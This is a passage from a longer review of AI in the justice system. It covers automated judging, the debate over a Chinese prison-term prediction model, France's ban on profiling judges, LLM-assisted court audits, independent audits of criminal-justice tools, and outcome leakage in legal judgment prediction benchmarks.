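Valvoda and colleagues describe a proposal to replace lower-tier judges, such as those in England's county courts, with software and keep human judges in the higher courts to hear appeals and set precedent. This largely answers the law-making objection. It also appeals to Vos, who thinks some people with injury claims would rather have a machine assess their damages than wait two years for a similar figure from a judge.

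Appeals usually reconsider the legal arguments and accept the facts found by the first court. If software wrongly classified a witness as lying, a human judge might never revisit the point. A right to a full rehearing would fix this, but it would take up some of the time the software saved. It would also help only people who appealed, and the software's owners would keep their influence over every other case.

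A stricter version would have a person review every automated decision. This saves time only if reviewing a decision takes less work than making one, and Satterthwaite points out that a judge who properly verifies a tool's output may have to redo the analysis. In a 2026 lecture in Sydney, Vos predicted that a judge facing 1,000 machine recommendations would end up approving them, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*. Finding out how often judges actually defer to tools requires data.

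Another reply is to limit automation to small or uncontested cases. Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) are otherwise sceptical of predicting judgments, but in *The Law and NLP* they see a possible use in low-stakes disputes that might never reach a court, where the alternative may be no decision at all. Vos has said that people with small claims often want a quick, free resolution more than a dependable one (Legal Futures, *Vos: People with small claims want speed more than justice*). Satterthwaite objects that a small sum can matter enormously to someone who depends on it, and that such people should not have to give up a human judge.

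Consent resolves part of this disagreement. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AI in Arbitration*, Vos is not greatly worried about businesses choosing AI arbitration, but thinks imposing machine decisions on parties to court proceedings is quite different. But the choice has to be real. Someone who must either accept a machine's ruling today or wait two years for a judge may agree only because the court is slow. Uncontested cases also need care, because a defendant who did not respond may not have understood the papers.

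Supporters can also point to the hidden habits of human judges. Manchanda and colleagues found that Harris County magistrates followed different rules in similar cases, and they argue that rules are comparatively easy to improve. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes a study in which a model trained to predict judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. One explanation is that the model reproduced the judges' general pattern without the distractions of individual cases. Publishing such a rule would let people criticise it before a court applied it to them.

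This reply is strong for frequent decisions with similar facts, such as bail, but weaker for new legal questions. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares legal rules with the written principles that AI developers use to guide models, and asks whether language can specify in advance how to act in new situations. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Caputo quotes, thought this was difficult because people cannot foresee all the facts and do not know exactly what they will want when those facts arise. Publishing an LLM's principles also does not guarantee that the model will follow them.

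A published rule would also give its author more power than any one magistrate now has, because it would apply across the whole court. If elected lawmakers adopted it openly and judges could depart from it by giving reasons, the public might have more control than it has over 21 unwritten rules. The objections about independence and concentrated power would still apply if a supplier or a ministry could change the rule without a public decision.

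## The dispute over studying judges and judgments with AI

Manchanda and colleagues found the unwritten rules of the Harris County magistrates by analysing thousands of past decisions. Research like this does not hand any decision to a machine, so most objections to automated judging do not apply to it. Its critics worry instead that defendants in the datasets may be identifiable, that a court may adopt a model built for research, and that judges may come under pressure once someone has ranked them. Much of the academic debate has been about one paper on Chinese criminal cases.

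### A model that predicts prison terms

In *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (2019), Chen, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict how many months in prison a Chinese court would impose for each of a defendant's crimes. Earlier models predicted only the total. Four of the five researchers worked at Gridsum, a company in Beijing.

The model receives the prosecution's written accusation and a list of charges. In the paper's example, Cui XX got into a conflict in a bar and later bit a police officer. The court gave him 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 months for obstructing public affairs, so the model should output two 12-month terms.

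The researchers collected 238,749 cases, covering 157 charges, from a website where China's Supreme People's Court publishes court records. A program searched each judgment for set phrases about imprisonment and extracted the charges and terms. Because the charges came from the judgment, the model did not have to predict guilt, only the punishment. It works roughly like this:

1. The model turns each word of the accusation into a list of numbers, which it adjusts to reflect the surrounding words.
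2. For the charge in question, a "gate" multiplies each number by a value between 0 and 1. Ideally, the words about the bite keep most of their weight for the charge of obstructing public affairs and lose it for the charge about the bar.
3. The model repeats these two steps. Three rounds gave the best results.
4. A further network combines what is left into one number, the predicted months.

During training, the researchers penalised errors according to their relative size:

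δ = |log(y + 1) − log(ŷ + 1)|

Here y is the court's term and ŷ is the model's. Predicting 12 months instead of 6 therefore counts as about the same error as predicting 120 instead of 60. To estimate a total sentence, the researchers averaged the longest single term and the sum of all the terms, with a cap of 240 months. For two 12-month terms, that gives (12 + 24) ÷ 2, or 18 months.

The model predicted 8.9% of the terms in the test cases exactly and came within 20% of the court's term 42.6% of the time, so most predictions were off by more than 20%. For a five-year sentence, a prediction within 20% can still be a year too long or too short.

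Chen and colleagues examined 100 examples to see where the model failed. Some accusations were long and involved several suspects. Others left out facts that affect sentencing, such as a recent prior offence. Some cases depended on rare circumstances, such as excessive self-defence. The researchers recognised that the model could learn past discrimination and that mistakes could cost people years of their lives. They still recommended using it as "one anonymous checker" in the "Review Phase", when other judges check a presiding judge's decision.

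### Should anyone have published it?

In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used the paper as a test case for whether some datasets and research tasks should be off limits. They said they did not want to shame the paper's authors. Much of their critique follows the questions in a data statement, a short document about where a dataset came from and who labelled it.

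They were concerned about the defendants' privacy. The dataset left out first names but kept surnames and other details such as places, which could identify someone from a small community or an ethnic minority. The paper mentioned no ethics review or contact with the defendants. Criminal records can also contain distressing details about victims.

Leins and colleagues also questioned the labels. The judges had in effect been the annotators, since the model learned to reproduce the sentences they imposed. But the paper gave no information about who these judges were, even though studies in other countries had found demographic bias in judicial decisions. The labels could also become outdated. If a court later annulled a conviction, the dataset would still contain the original sentence and imply that the person was guilty.

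Their deepest objection was to the intended use. They asked how much weight a judge should give to such a model, and what biases it might bring into sentencing. They thought algorithms arguably should not be used at all in decisions about human freedom.

It is harder to settle who has the authority to stop such research. The 2019 conference that accepted the paper had given its reviewers no ethical rules for rejecting it. The 2020 conference reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. Leins and colleagues doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body, should be the gatekeeper or had the resources for it. Other fields offered no obvious model. The Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing work on bird flu, while OpenAI decided for itself to release its GPT-2 language model in stages.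 Leins and colleagues made modest practical proposals: a data statement with every new dataset, and possibly a structured risk assessment with every released model.

### The argument from academic freedom

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defended the publication of the paper. They had themselves worked on an earlier study that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Leins and colleagues had described that study's purpose as closer to "social good", though they thought it too needed better documentation. The defence runs roughly like this:

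1. Scholars should be free to choose their topics and methods without undue outside pressure.
2. An ethical assessment should therefore start from a presumption that the research may go ahead.
3. Evidence of a clear or at least significantly probable harm can rebut the presumption, but speculation cannot.
4. The people who object to the research have to provide that evidence.
5. Leins and colleagues did not provide it, so the paper was acceptable.

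Tsarapatsanis and Aletras think this holds whether academic freedom is valuable for its results or is a right researchers have regardless of them. They think academic freedom has to be weighed against other values, including privacy, and does not always take priority.

They also argue that ethical standards differ between countries. The European Union and Australia protect personal data strictly, but many other countries do not, and researchers elsewhere may reasonably ask why they should follow European rules. Courts, including those in Europe, have long made trials and judgments public so that people can see how the state uses force against individuals. The Chinese records were already public, so any intrusion came mainly from the public database.

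Finally, they warn against "moralism", meaning judging research by moral demands that go well beyond the law and a few minimal norms, such as not harming others. They argue that a research community does not take its members' freedom seriously if it imposes wider moral goals on them.

The presumption is reasonable, but step 4 puts critics in a difficult position. Researchers know their own data best, and outsiders can hardly estimate how many defendants are identifiable if nobody has documented the dataset's contents. A data statement would provide some of that evidence without banning any topic. Academic freedom is therefore a stronger argument against a ban than against a duty to document.

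The argument from different norms is also incomplete. Even if European privacy rules are unusual, that does not show what defendants in China could reasonably expect. The tradition of public trials justifies letting people read judgments to check on the courts, but compiling more than 200,000 judgments to predict sentences is a different use.

Both sides also seem to have misunderstood where the cases came from. Leins and colleagues wrote that decisions of the Supreme People's Court cannot be appealed, and Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argued that supreme courts issue final judgments, so the cases would almost never be reopened. But Chen and colleagues say only that the Supreme People's Court published the records, not that it decided the cases. The collection contains more than 200,000 criminal cases, including one about a conflict in a bar, and appears to come from ordinary courts. If so, higher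 courts may have overturned some of the sentences, and the objection about outdated labels is stronger than either side assumed.

### How likely was it that courts would use the model?

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras thought the chance of an unacceptable use in court was small, "not to say almost completely theoretical". They saw no evidence that the Chinese authorities intended such a radical reform of the judicial system. They acknowledged that they were not experts on Chinese law or politics and might be wrong.

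The original paper gave reasons for doubt. Its authors had recommended a place for the model in the courts, and most of them worked for a company that could have developed it further. Their proposal did not need radical reform either, because judges would have kept deciding cases and the model would only have checked the results. Leins and colleagues had asked about this kind of use, in which a model informs judges but does not replace them.

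Later accounts of Chinese courts make the risk look less remote. A sentence checker would fit easily alongside the monitoring tools that Satterthwaite describes, or the Jiangxi platform for comparing judges. These examples show that it is practically possible to supervise judges with software, though not that any court used the 2019 model or that Chinese judges relied on predicted prison terms when the two sides were writing. The presumption in favour of publication therefore needed better support than the claim that court use was almost entirely theoretical.

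Even a real risk would not necessarily have justified rejecting the paper. Withholding it might have made little difference, since other researchers had already published similar datasets and models. Publication also let outsiders see that most of the predictions differed from the term the court imposed by more than 20%. A company that developed such a model privately would not have had to disclose such errors.

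### France's ban on profiling judges

Leins and colleagues also wrote that France had made it illegal "to analyse algorithmically any decision made by a judge". The law is narrower. Article 33 of the justice reform of March 2019 bans reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices. The wording comes from *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018). The penalties go up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, describes the enacted offence in the same terms.

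A researcher can therefore still train a model on French judgments, predict outcomes from the facts of a case, or study how courts treat a certain kind of claim. But a French version of the Harris County study would probably be illegal, because the researchers fitted a separate model to each magistrate. Replacing names with labels such as "Judge 4" in the published results might not help, since the researchers would already have used the judges' identities to sort the cases. The ban makes no exception for academic research, and it applies to a study that has the prohibited effect even if that was not its purpose.

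French lawmakers tried to keep justice public without letting people rank judges. In *Amendement n° CL725*, which they later withdrew, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) pointed out that court hearings are public and that no European country then hid judges' names. Terlier and colleagues accepted that judges' names would normally stay visible, but wanted to prevent claims that one judge was harsher than another, or ruled more often for women than for men.

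Judges have practical reasons to support the ban. In a note to a government working group, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest union of French judges, warned that public ratings could pressure judges to change how they rule. Ratings can also be misleading because a criminal case may be decided by a panel whose members change at almost every hearing, so a presiding judge's severe record may not reflect that judge's own views. The union also fears "forum shopping", in which litigants look for a court likely to favour them.

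Some analysts see little use for judges' names. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, the blogger pommedeterresautee, a developer of the French legal analysis project SupraLegem, says that the names added nothing to the project's kind of analysis but made misuse easier. This is plausible for research on how courts interpret a law, but research on whether the result depends on the judge needs the names. The researchers in Harris County could not have shown that the choice of magistrate matters without knowing who decided each case.

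The main argument against the ban is that people cannot ask a court to correct differences between judges if nobody may measure them. The ban may also deter the wrong people. According to the union, people can still build statistical models of judges and spread the results on social media despite the ban. A university researcher who publishes under their own name has more reason to fear prosecution than someone who posts anonymously.

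The debate has since moved from how names may be used to whether they should be public at all. In April 2025, published rulings still normally showed them, according to AHJUCAF (2025), an association of French-speaking supreme courts. The union wants the names of judges and clerks removed from every ruling published as open data. It describes a judge who was collecting a child from school when another parent demanded an explanation for an acquittal. Judges can already ask to have their names hidden for safety or privacy reasons, but the union says search engines may keep showing the ruling with the name in it.

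In the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), the working group recommended almost unanimously that courts hide the names of judges, clerks and lawyers before publishing rulings. It also proposed keeping the ban on profiling and letting companies and researchers get fuller versions of the rulings under licences that set conditions for their use.

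Article 10 of a government bill, the *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (Sénat), took up the idea. The Senate limited the measure to judges and clerks, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. In June 2026 the lower house voted to delete the article. *Amendement n° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026), one of the adopted amendments, cited the public interest in open court data. *Amendement n° 6* (Houlié, 2026), also adopted, argued that hiding the names would make rulings harder to understand and weaken the analysis of case law. A further proposal to delete the article, also published by the Assemblée nationale, stressed that judges rule in the name of the French people. The two houses then had to negotiate a common text, and parliament gave final approval to the bill on 9 July 2026 (Sénat, *Séance du 9 juillet 2026*, 2026).

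Hiding judges' names affects more people than banning profiling does. A reporter reading a judge's rulings in a single controversial case needs to know who the judge is, even without building a profile. Licences could preserve access for approved researchers, but someone would have to decide who qualifies to examine the courts.

### Using AI to hold courts to account

Supporters of this research think the public needs more information about how courts behave. Shastri, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs*, propose using LLMs to find evidence of bias in court files. They want to examine the conduct of the people who run the court process, whereas Chen and colleagues had treated the court's sentence as the right answer and analysed the defendant's conduct.

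Their main example is the case of Curtis Flowers, a Black man whom Mississippi tried six times for murder. Four of the trials ended in convictions and death sentences, all later overturned. In US criminal trials, each side can reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, but the Supreme Court has banned rejecting them solely because of race. Judges seldom see a pattern of such rejections because each deals with one jury at a time.

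Journalists at American Public Media went to the courthouses, scanned the files and built a dataset of about 305 trials from 1992 to 2017. This took seven people almost a year. They found that prosecutors had rejected Black jurors at 4.5 times the rate of white jurors. The findings added to the pressure on Doug Evans, the prosecutor in the Flowers trials, who eventually resigned.

Shastri and colleagues tested whether an LLM could do some of this work. They gave GPT-4 Turbo transcripts from 50 of the Mississippi trials, and files from 105 Massachusetts eviction cases that other researchers had coded by hand. The eviction files could show, for example, how often a settlement led to a tenant losing their home. Shastri's team ran each task five times per case and gave the model no worked examples.

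| Information to extract | Type of case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the selected jurors | Jury selection | 81.6% |
| Whether either side alleged a discriminatory rejection | Jury selection | 23.2% |
| Number of men and women on the jury | Jury selection | 3.6% |
| Postcode of the property | Eviction | 95.8% |
| How the case ended | Eviction | 94.9% |
| Type of landlord | Eviction | 89.7% |
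| Type of settlement | Eviction | 88.6% |
| Whether the landlord had a lawyer | Eviction | 71.0% |
| Whether the court issued an order to remove the tenant | Eviction | 68.8% |

The model did well when a document stated the answer plainly but much worse when it had to combine information from a long transcript or apply legal knowledge. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on allegations of discrimination from 23.2% to 76.8%, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from a lack of guidance on what to look for.

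Counting male and female jurors remained difficult. In one transcript, the model miscounted because the judge misread a juror's name and then corrected it. The researchers gave an older model, GPT-3.5, only the final roll call, after fine-tuning it on similar examples. It got both counts exactly right 34% of the time. Its combined error for men and women averaged 1.4 jurors, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4 Turbo on full transcripts.

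Small errors like these could still change an audit's conclusions. The fine-tuned model's average ratio of women to men on the juries was 1.29, close to the true figure of 1.36, but the model got the majority sex wrong in 11 of the 50 cases. When the researchers ranked ten prosecutors by the share of women on their juries, the fine-tuned model put five in the wrong place. GPT-4 Turbo misplaced nine and moved Evans from first to fourth. Before publishing a finding about a named person, an auditor would need to check the underlying cases by hand.

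These models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but better models would not fix the problems with the records themselves. Many files exist only on paper in a courthouse, and clerks may destroy them after a set period. Judges and lawyers write important details in the margins, where text recognition software often fails. Record-keeping rules also differ between states. Shastri and colleagues warn that wealthy areas tend to keep better records, so automated audits may work best where people need them least.

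They want courts to use standard formats, store files in digital databases and type up handwritten notes. These changes would make many audits cheaper, but an audit of individual judges or prosecutors would also need records of who made each decision. If courts removed the names from public rulings, as the French working group proposed, an outside auditor would need a licence to audit individuals.

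## The case for outside audits, and the objections to them

The Mississippi jury study used software to check up on courts. Several researchers and campaign groups also want outsiders to check the software that courts themselves use. Their argument starts from the reasons a court owes the people it binds:

1. A court's authority rests partly on giving reasons that other people can check.
2. If a tool influenced a decision, people cannot fully check the reasons without knowing how well the tool works.
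3. A litigant sees only one case, and some faults show up only across many cases.
4. A tool that many judges share can repeat the same fault in all their cases.
5. The people who built, bought or chose a tool have an interest in good news about it.
6. So someone independent of them should examine many cases and be free to report the findings.

The Offender Assessment System (OASys) shows that some flaws can be found only by examining many cases. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used it since 2001 to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, and some of its scores appear in the reports courts read before sentencing. It is mainly a questionnaire combined with formulas, not a language tool. Prisoners told the civil liberties group Statewatch (*UK*) that their assessments listed the wrong offences or falsely linked them to gangs. People can spot such errors in their own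 files, although the prisoners found it very hard to get them corrected. But an official evaluation also found that the scores predicted reoffending less accurately for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones, which nobody could have discovered from a single file.

Shared faults are more serious because a tool can spread quickly. Probation staff use a program called Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise meetings. It had summarised more than 150,000 by 12 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), and more than 1.2 million by 29 July, according to a Ministry of Justice update. As an illustration, if one summary in 100 contained a serious error, about 12,000 records would be flawed. An officer who had used the tool for 300 meetings would have seen only about three of these errors and might put them down to bad luck.

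Self-interest does not always stop owners from looking for faults in their tools and admitting them. The government itself produced the finding about ethnicity. The prison and probation service also changed its formula for predicting sexual reoffending after retesting its tools, according to an official reply that Statewatch obtained. But owners also choose what to test and whether to publish the results. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software for analysing DNA evidence. Investigators had used some of these programs in thousands of cases before independent studies found important flaws.

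### What outsiders could find out in 2022, and what they can find out now

Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022), in *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, surveyed software used across the UK criminal justice system, from police patrol planning to prisons. Few of the tools worked with language, but the survey shows how hard it is for outsiders to find out about official software. The researchers wanted to know what each tool was for, who used it and how, and whether anyone had evaluated it properly. They found no complete list of tools, so they compiled their own from government websites, news articles, freedom of information requests and conversations with police officers, though it was still incomplete.

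Even when researchers could identify a tool, they often could not tell whether it worked. Avon and Somerset Police said its analytics supported better decisions and that users were satisfied, but it was unclear how the force measured success. A prison tool that suggested security categories relied on intelligence reports, and the researchers could not find out what quality checks those reports went through. Police forces could introduce a tool without a trial, and when they did run trials, they often did not publish the results.

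It was also unclear who was supposed to check the tools. Staff were expected to question a tool's output, local managers to make sure it was fair, and volunteer ethics committees to advise on whether to use it. Zilka and colleagues concluded that often none of them had enough data, skill, time and money for the job. They proposed that a suitable public body help agencies choose tools and make sure they are properly tested before use. They also proposed that agencies publish the test results unless security prevents it, and let independent teams, such as academics, examine the tools wherever possible.

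More information has become public since then. In 2025 the government required central departments and their arm's-length bodies to publish a standard record of how and why they use algorithmic tools. They had published 125 by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The public register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes a record for a program that transcribes the oral decisions of immigration and asylum judges. These records make it easier to know what to audit, but the organisations using the tools write them. When officials asked members of the public about such records, people said specialists should be able to scrutinise them on the public's behalf, according to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparent government.

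Researchers can now study OASys too. In November 2024 the Ministry of Justice opened data from assessments made between 2011 and 2023, with more than 1,100 variables, according to ADR UK's *New assessment data to give insights into complex needs of offenders* (2024). Researchers can link these assessments to other court and prison records, which should help them check predictions against later outcomes. They must first get official accreditation and then apply to the ministry, which is responsible for the system they want to examine.

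No complete list of tools existed yet in 2026. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) announced a map of 70 AI tools in criminal justice in England and Wales, including tools in trials or development. The team spent a year building the map and interviewing people who knew the tools. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports that the team found 27 in live use and that more than half of the 70 came from commercial suppliers. A national police AI centre promised a public register for autumn 2026. But Statewatch's *England and Wales* reports that forces may be able to leave out information exempt from freedom of information requests, and that completing the register does not appear to be compulsory.

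O'Reilly (2026), in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, says that the courts service for England and Wales tests and monitors every AI tool before and after introducing it. In its principles, the service promises the public "relevant information" about the tools, subject to security and intellectual property concerns, and a way to challenge their outputs. It does not promise there to publish the test results or to let outsiders run their own tests. Public evaluations are still rare, as Sargeant found, so outsiders can now learn much more about which tools exist than about how well they work.

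### Audits as badges, and auditors with something to lose

One objection is that an audit can make an unacceptable use look respectable. Suppose an auditor finds that a program for predicting prison terms is equally accurate for every ethnic group. A court could cite the report as proof that the program is safe, even though the auditor never asked whether courts should predict prison terms at all. Good results also would not address Valvoda and colleagues' worry about concentrated power.

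Zilka and colleagues found that police ethics committees often saw a project only after a force had put a lot of time and money into it, which can create pressure to approve the project or patch its problems. An early audit with real consequences would help. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the campaign group Liberty calls for compulsory independent tests before police use an AI system on communities, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory.

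This is a good answer for tools that fail the test, but a passing result could still make a bad use look legitimate. Better testing cannot solve this, because whether a use is acceptable is partly a moral and constitutional question. Lawmakers and judges have to answer that question before they commission an audit, and auditors should state plainly in their reports that they have not answered it.

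Auditors also have a financial reason to go easy on a client who might hire them again. A court system could reduce this pressure by having a separate body choose the auditor, fixing the fee in advance and guaranteeing the auditor's right to publish. US financial regulators' guidance for banks offers a useful model for internal checks. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, explains that the regulators ask banks to have independent teams challenge their models, and to give those teams enough influence to get the models changed.

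Someone still has to pay for outside audits. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered banning pretrial risk assessment tools, which help judges decide whom to hold in jail before trial, unless the tools were "free from bias". One witness asked who would assess the tools for bias and who would fund the work. Lawmakers dropped the ban and kept only the bill's transparency rules, which passed almost unanimously. Public funding would remove the supplier's influence, but a ministry that bought a tool for the courts might also prefer a favourable report.

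### Trade secrets, sealed files and models that change

Suppliers often say that they cannot reveal how their products work without giving away trade secrets. London's Metropolitan Police told Parliament that this had made it difficult to get enough information from them. Moore and colleagues reply that secrecy may be acceptable in software that recommends films, but not in software that helps decide whether someone goes to jail. They want governments to make transparency a condition of purchase. They argue that people need a clear account of the system's logic, and that independent testers need to be able to check the developer's claims about accuracy. In their view, publishing the source code is neither always necessary nor enough.

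Idaho's law shows that a legislature can override developers' trade-secret claims. It lets the public inspect, audit and test the documents and data used to create pretrial risk tools. Its effect is hard to judge, though, because the state's largest county uses a simple questionnaire, and O'Shaughnessy found no evidence that other counties had adopted anything more sophisticated.

A court that makes audit access a condition of purchase also needs bargaining power. It can refuse to buy a specialist sentencing program, but it has less influence over a company whose general-purpose model has many other customers. If the company refuses access, an auditor may have to work from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

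Sealed files are harder to audit because the secrecy protects children, victims or asylum seekers rather than a company. Researchers could study the files in a secure setting, as they do with OASys data, and publish only overall results, but readers could not check the underlying cases and would have to trust the auditor. Testing the tool on invented cases avoids this problem, but those cases may be simpler or tidier than real ones.

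The objection that audits go out of date applies even to a tool that never changes. Moore and colleagues give the example of a risk formula developed before an area introduced new programmes to keep defendants out of trouble. If the programmes work, the old formula will overestimate the risk. A tool can also be unbiased in one city and biased in another. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits in every jurisdiction that uses a tool, and note that California requires one every three years for pretrial risk formulas.

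Three years is much too long for an LLM that its supplier may replace within months. A court could ask the supplier to keep a version available for a fixed period, record which version it used in each case, and repeat the tests before switching. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the court can only keep checking samples of its output. The old report is still evidence about the cases in which the court used the old version, and some litigants in those cases may have grounds to challenge the result.

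### When the government orders the audit

An audit can itself threaten judicial independence. Suppose a ministry gave judges an AI assistant, then ordered an audit that recorded how often each judge rejected its suggestions. The ministry would learn which judges resisted the tool, and judges might start to follow the suggestions to avoid attention. Satterthwaite describes the monitoring of judges in China, which makes this fear plausible.

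Auditors can test many of these tools without evaluating the judges who use them. They can compare a transcript with the recording, or a summary with the full file, without knowing which judge used it. The judiciary could also choose the auditor and control access to court files, in line with Satterthwaite's proposal that judges govern the tools that affect their decisions.

This answer is weaker when an audit examines whether judges rely on a tool too much, because the auditor then needs records of what the judges did. Removing the judges' names helps, but in a small court people may easily guess who they are. Giving the judiciary control also creates a conflict of interest, since judges would choose who checks a tool they selected. A promise that the judiciary cannot block publication would reduce this conflict, but the judiciary could still influence the findings by deciding which files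 the auditor sees.

### Who could do the work

| Possible auditor | Independence | Access | Skill | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judiciary | Independent of government, but judges use the tools | Best placed to open court files, including sealed ones | Strong in law, often weak in software | Controls its own reports |
| A regulator | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Strong if the law lets it demand information | Depends on its staff and budget | The law may keep its findings secret |
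| Universities | Often good, but some academics help build tools | Usually needs the owner's permission | Strong, if lawyers and computer scientists work together | Usually good, but data agreements may limit it |
| Campaign groups | Independent of courts and suppliers, but committed to a cause | Mostly public records and people's own accounts | Varies widely | Free to publish what they lawfully obtain |

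Judges could protect sealed files and their own independence better than anyone else, but they would need technical help. In *AI in Criminal Justice*, Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026) warn that thousands of under-resourced US criminal justice bodies, including courts, lack the expertise to evaluate AI tools rigorously, and that vendors market the tools directly to the people who use them.

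A regulator can lack the resources to make full use of its legal powers. Colorado's insurance regulator can require insurers to explain how they use outside consumer data in their predictive models, but O'Shaughnessy points out that the regulator oversees hundreds of insurers with a limited staff and budget. The law also keeps the insurers' information from the public, so outsiders cannot catch what the regulator misses.

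Universities have more of the necessary skills, but their independence varies by project. Zilka and colleagues list a burglary prediction program that University College London developed with West Yorkshire Police, and a risk tool that Durham police designed with the University of Cambridge. Even academics who did not help build a tool may hesitate to criticise an agency whose data they will need again.

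Campaign groups can ask questions that officials would prefer to avoid. Statewatch used freedom of information law to establish that staff had completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week, and it published prisoners' complaints about errors. But such groups seldom have access to enough case files to measure accuracy, and they may turn to other issues. A national organisation used Idaho's law to obtain records, but O'Shaughnessy found that local groups had not kept up a campaign focused on pretrial tools. Without funding for people to review the records, oversight under such a law depends on volunteers and researchers.

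The strongest arrangement would therefore divide the work. A public body with legal powers could demand access and pay for the tests, and university teams with no stake in the tool could run them and publish the results. Judges could set the rules for sealed files, and campaign groups could suggest what to investigate. This fits Zilka and colleagues' two proposals. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Council on Criminal Justice, 2026) similarly recommends independent expert testing and public disclosure of basic information about tools, including those that agencies are only considering.

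Auditors would also have to look beyond the courts' own software. About 40% of the tools on the Northumbria map use generative AI for at least one task. Evdoxia Taka, one of the project's researchers, told Statewatch that such a tool could accidentally add something to a witness statement and make a weak case look stronger. If a court's summarising tool then summarised that statement accurately, it might pass an audit even though the judge read something the witness never said.

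## Do test scores show how a tool will perform in court?

An auditor checking whether a tool works will probably start with published test scores. In legal judgment prediction, many scores are above 90%. Most are poor evidence of how a tool will perform in future cases, because the models were given text that judges wrote after deciding who won.

### How the answer gets into the facts

Suppose a warehouse worker, Dana, tells an employment tribunal that she lost her job for complaining about unpaid overtime. Her employer says it dismissed her for being late. Before the hearing, anyone trying to predict the result has two conflicting accounts, some emails and a timesheet. The judge hears the witnesses, believes the employer and writes a judgment. Its "facts" section records that Dana was late eleven times, that her manager warned her twice, and that she failed to show that anyone had read her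 complaint.

A researcher later removes the ruling, gives the facts section to a model and asks who won. The model can easily guess the employer, because the words "failed to show" and the judge's choice of what to include both reveal the result. If the judge had believed Dana, the section might have opened with her complaint and mentioned the lateness only in passing. No facts section existed when Dana was deciding whether to bring a claim.

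Part of the confusion comes from the word "prediction", which in machine learning often just means classification, as Medvedeva and McBride point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023). Medvedeva and other colleagues had earlier proposed separating three tasks:

- **Outcome identification:** the model reads a finished judgment, including passages that state or imply the result, and works out who won. This could help someone sort an archive.
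- **Outcome-based categorisation:** the model reads part of a finished judgment, such as the facts, and sorts it by result. This can show which descriptions tend to go with which results.
- **Outcome forecasting:** the model reads only what existed before the decision, such as Dana's claim form and her employer's reply.

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023 and found only 12 with data suited to forecasting court decisions, 7 of which used text. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private. The 12 papers reported accuracy between 56% and 79%, while other researchers had reported 98% for the European Court of Human Rights and 99% for French courts.

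The clearest comparison comes from a 2021 experiment on the European Court of Human Rights that Medvedeva and McBride describe. The researchers trained models on the facts in final judgments, then on the facts the court publishes soon after receiving an application. The best model's F1 score was 0.92 with the facts from judgments and 0.64 with the facts published earlier.

It is also possible to calculate F1 directly from counts, without first working out precision and recall:

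F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose the court found a violation in 60 of 100 cases, and a model predicted a violation in 50 cases and was right in 45 of them. It had 45 hits, 5 false alarms and 15 misses, so its F1 is 90/110, or 0.82. A program that always predicted a violation would still score 120/160, or 0.75. To expose this kind of guessing, researchers often calculate F1 for each possible outcome and take the average, called macro-F1. The model's macro-F1 is 0.80, while the program's is only 0.38.

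Leaks may not explain the whole fall from 0.92 to 0.64, since early documents can also lack facts that come out later and affect the decision. But a forecaster doesn't have those facts either, so 0.64 is still the more relevant score. Both scores are outdated because they come from a much older kind of model than today's LLMs.

Even if a tool forecast decisions well, that would not be a reason for a judge to follow its forecast. Medvedeva and McBride think judges should not use these systems to make decisions, or to check whether a proposed decision matches the prediction. That would rule out the "anonymous checker" that Chen and colleagues recommended for Chinese sentencing.

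### What happens when researchers remove the leaks

Documents from before a decision are hard to get, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the result from finished judgments. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried this with 33,158 claims from 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal decisions. Given a short description of each claim and an LLM's summary of the facts, a model had to predict whether the claim won, lost or ended some other way. The summary instructions were meant to keep the result out, but human reviewers still found wording that revealed or hinted at it in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims.

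The best simple model relied on 5,000 three-word phrases. An LLM picked out 200 of them as likely giveaways, such as "claimant failed to", and the researchers tested the model with and without these phrases.

| What made the prediction | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Simple model, all 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Simple model, only the 200 suspected giveaways | 0.561 |
| Simple model, giveaways removed from the test cases only | 0.609 |
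| Simple model, retrained without the giveaways | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek, an LLM, with no examples | 0.47 |
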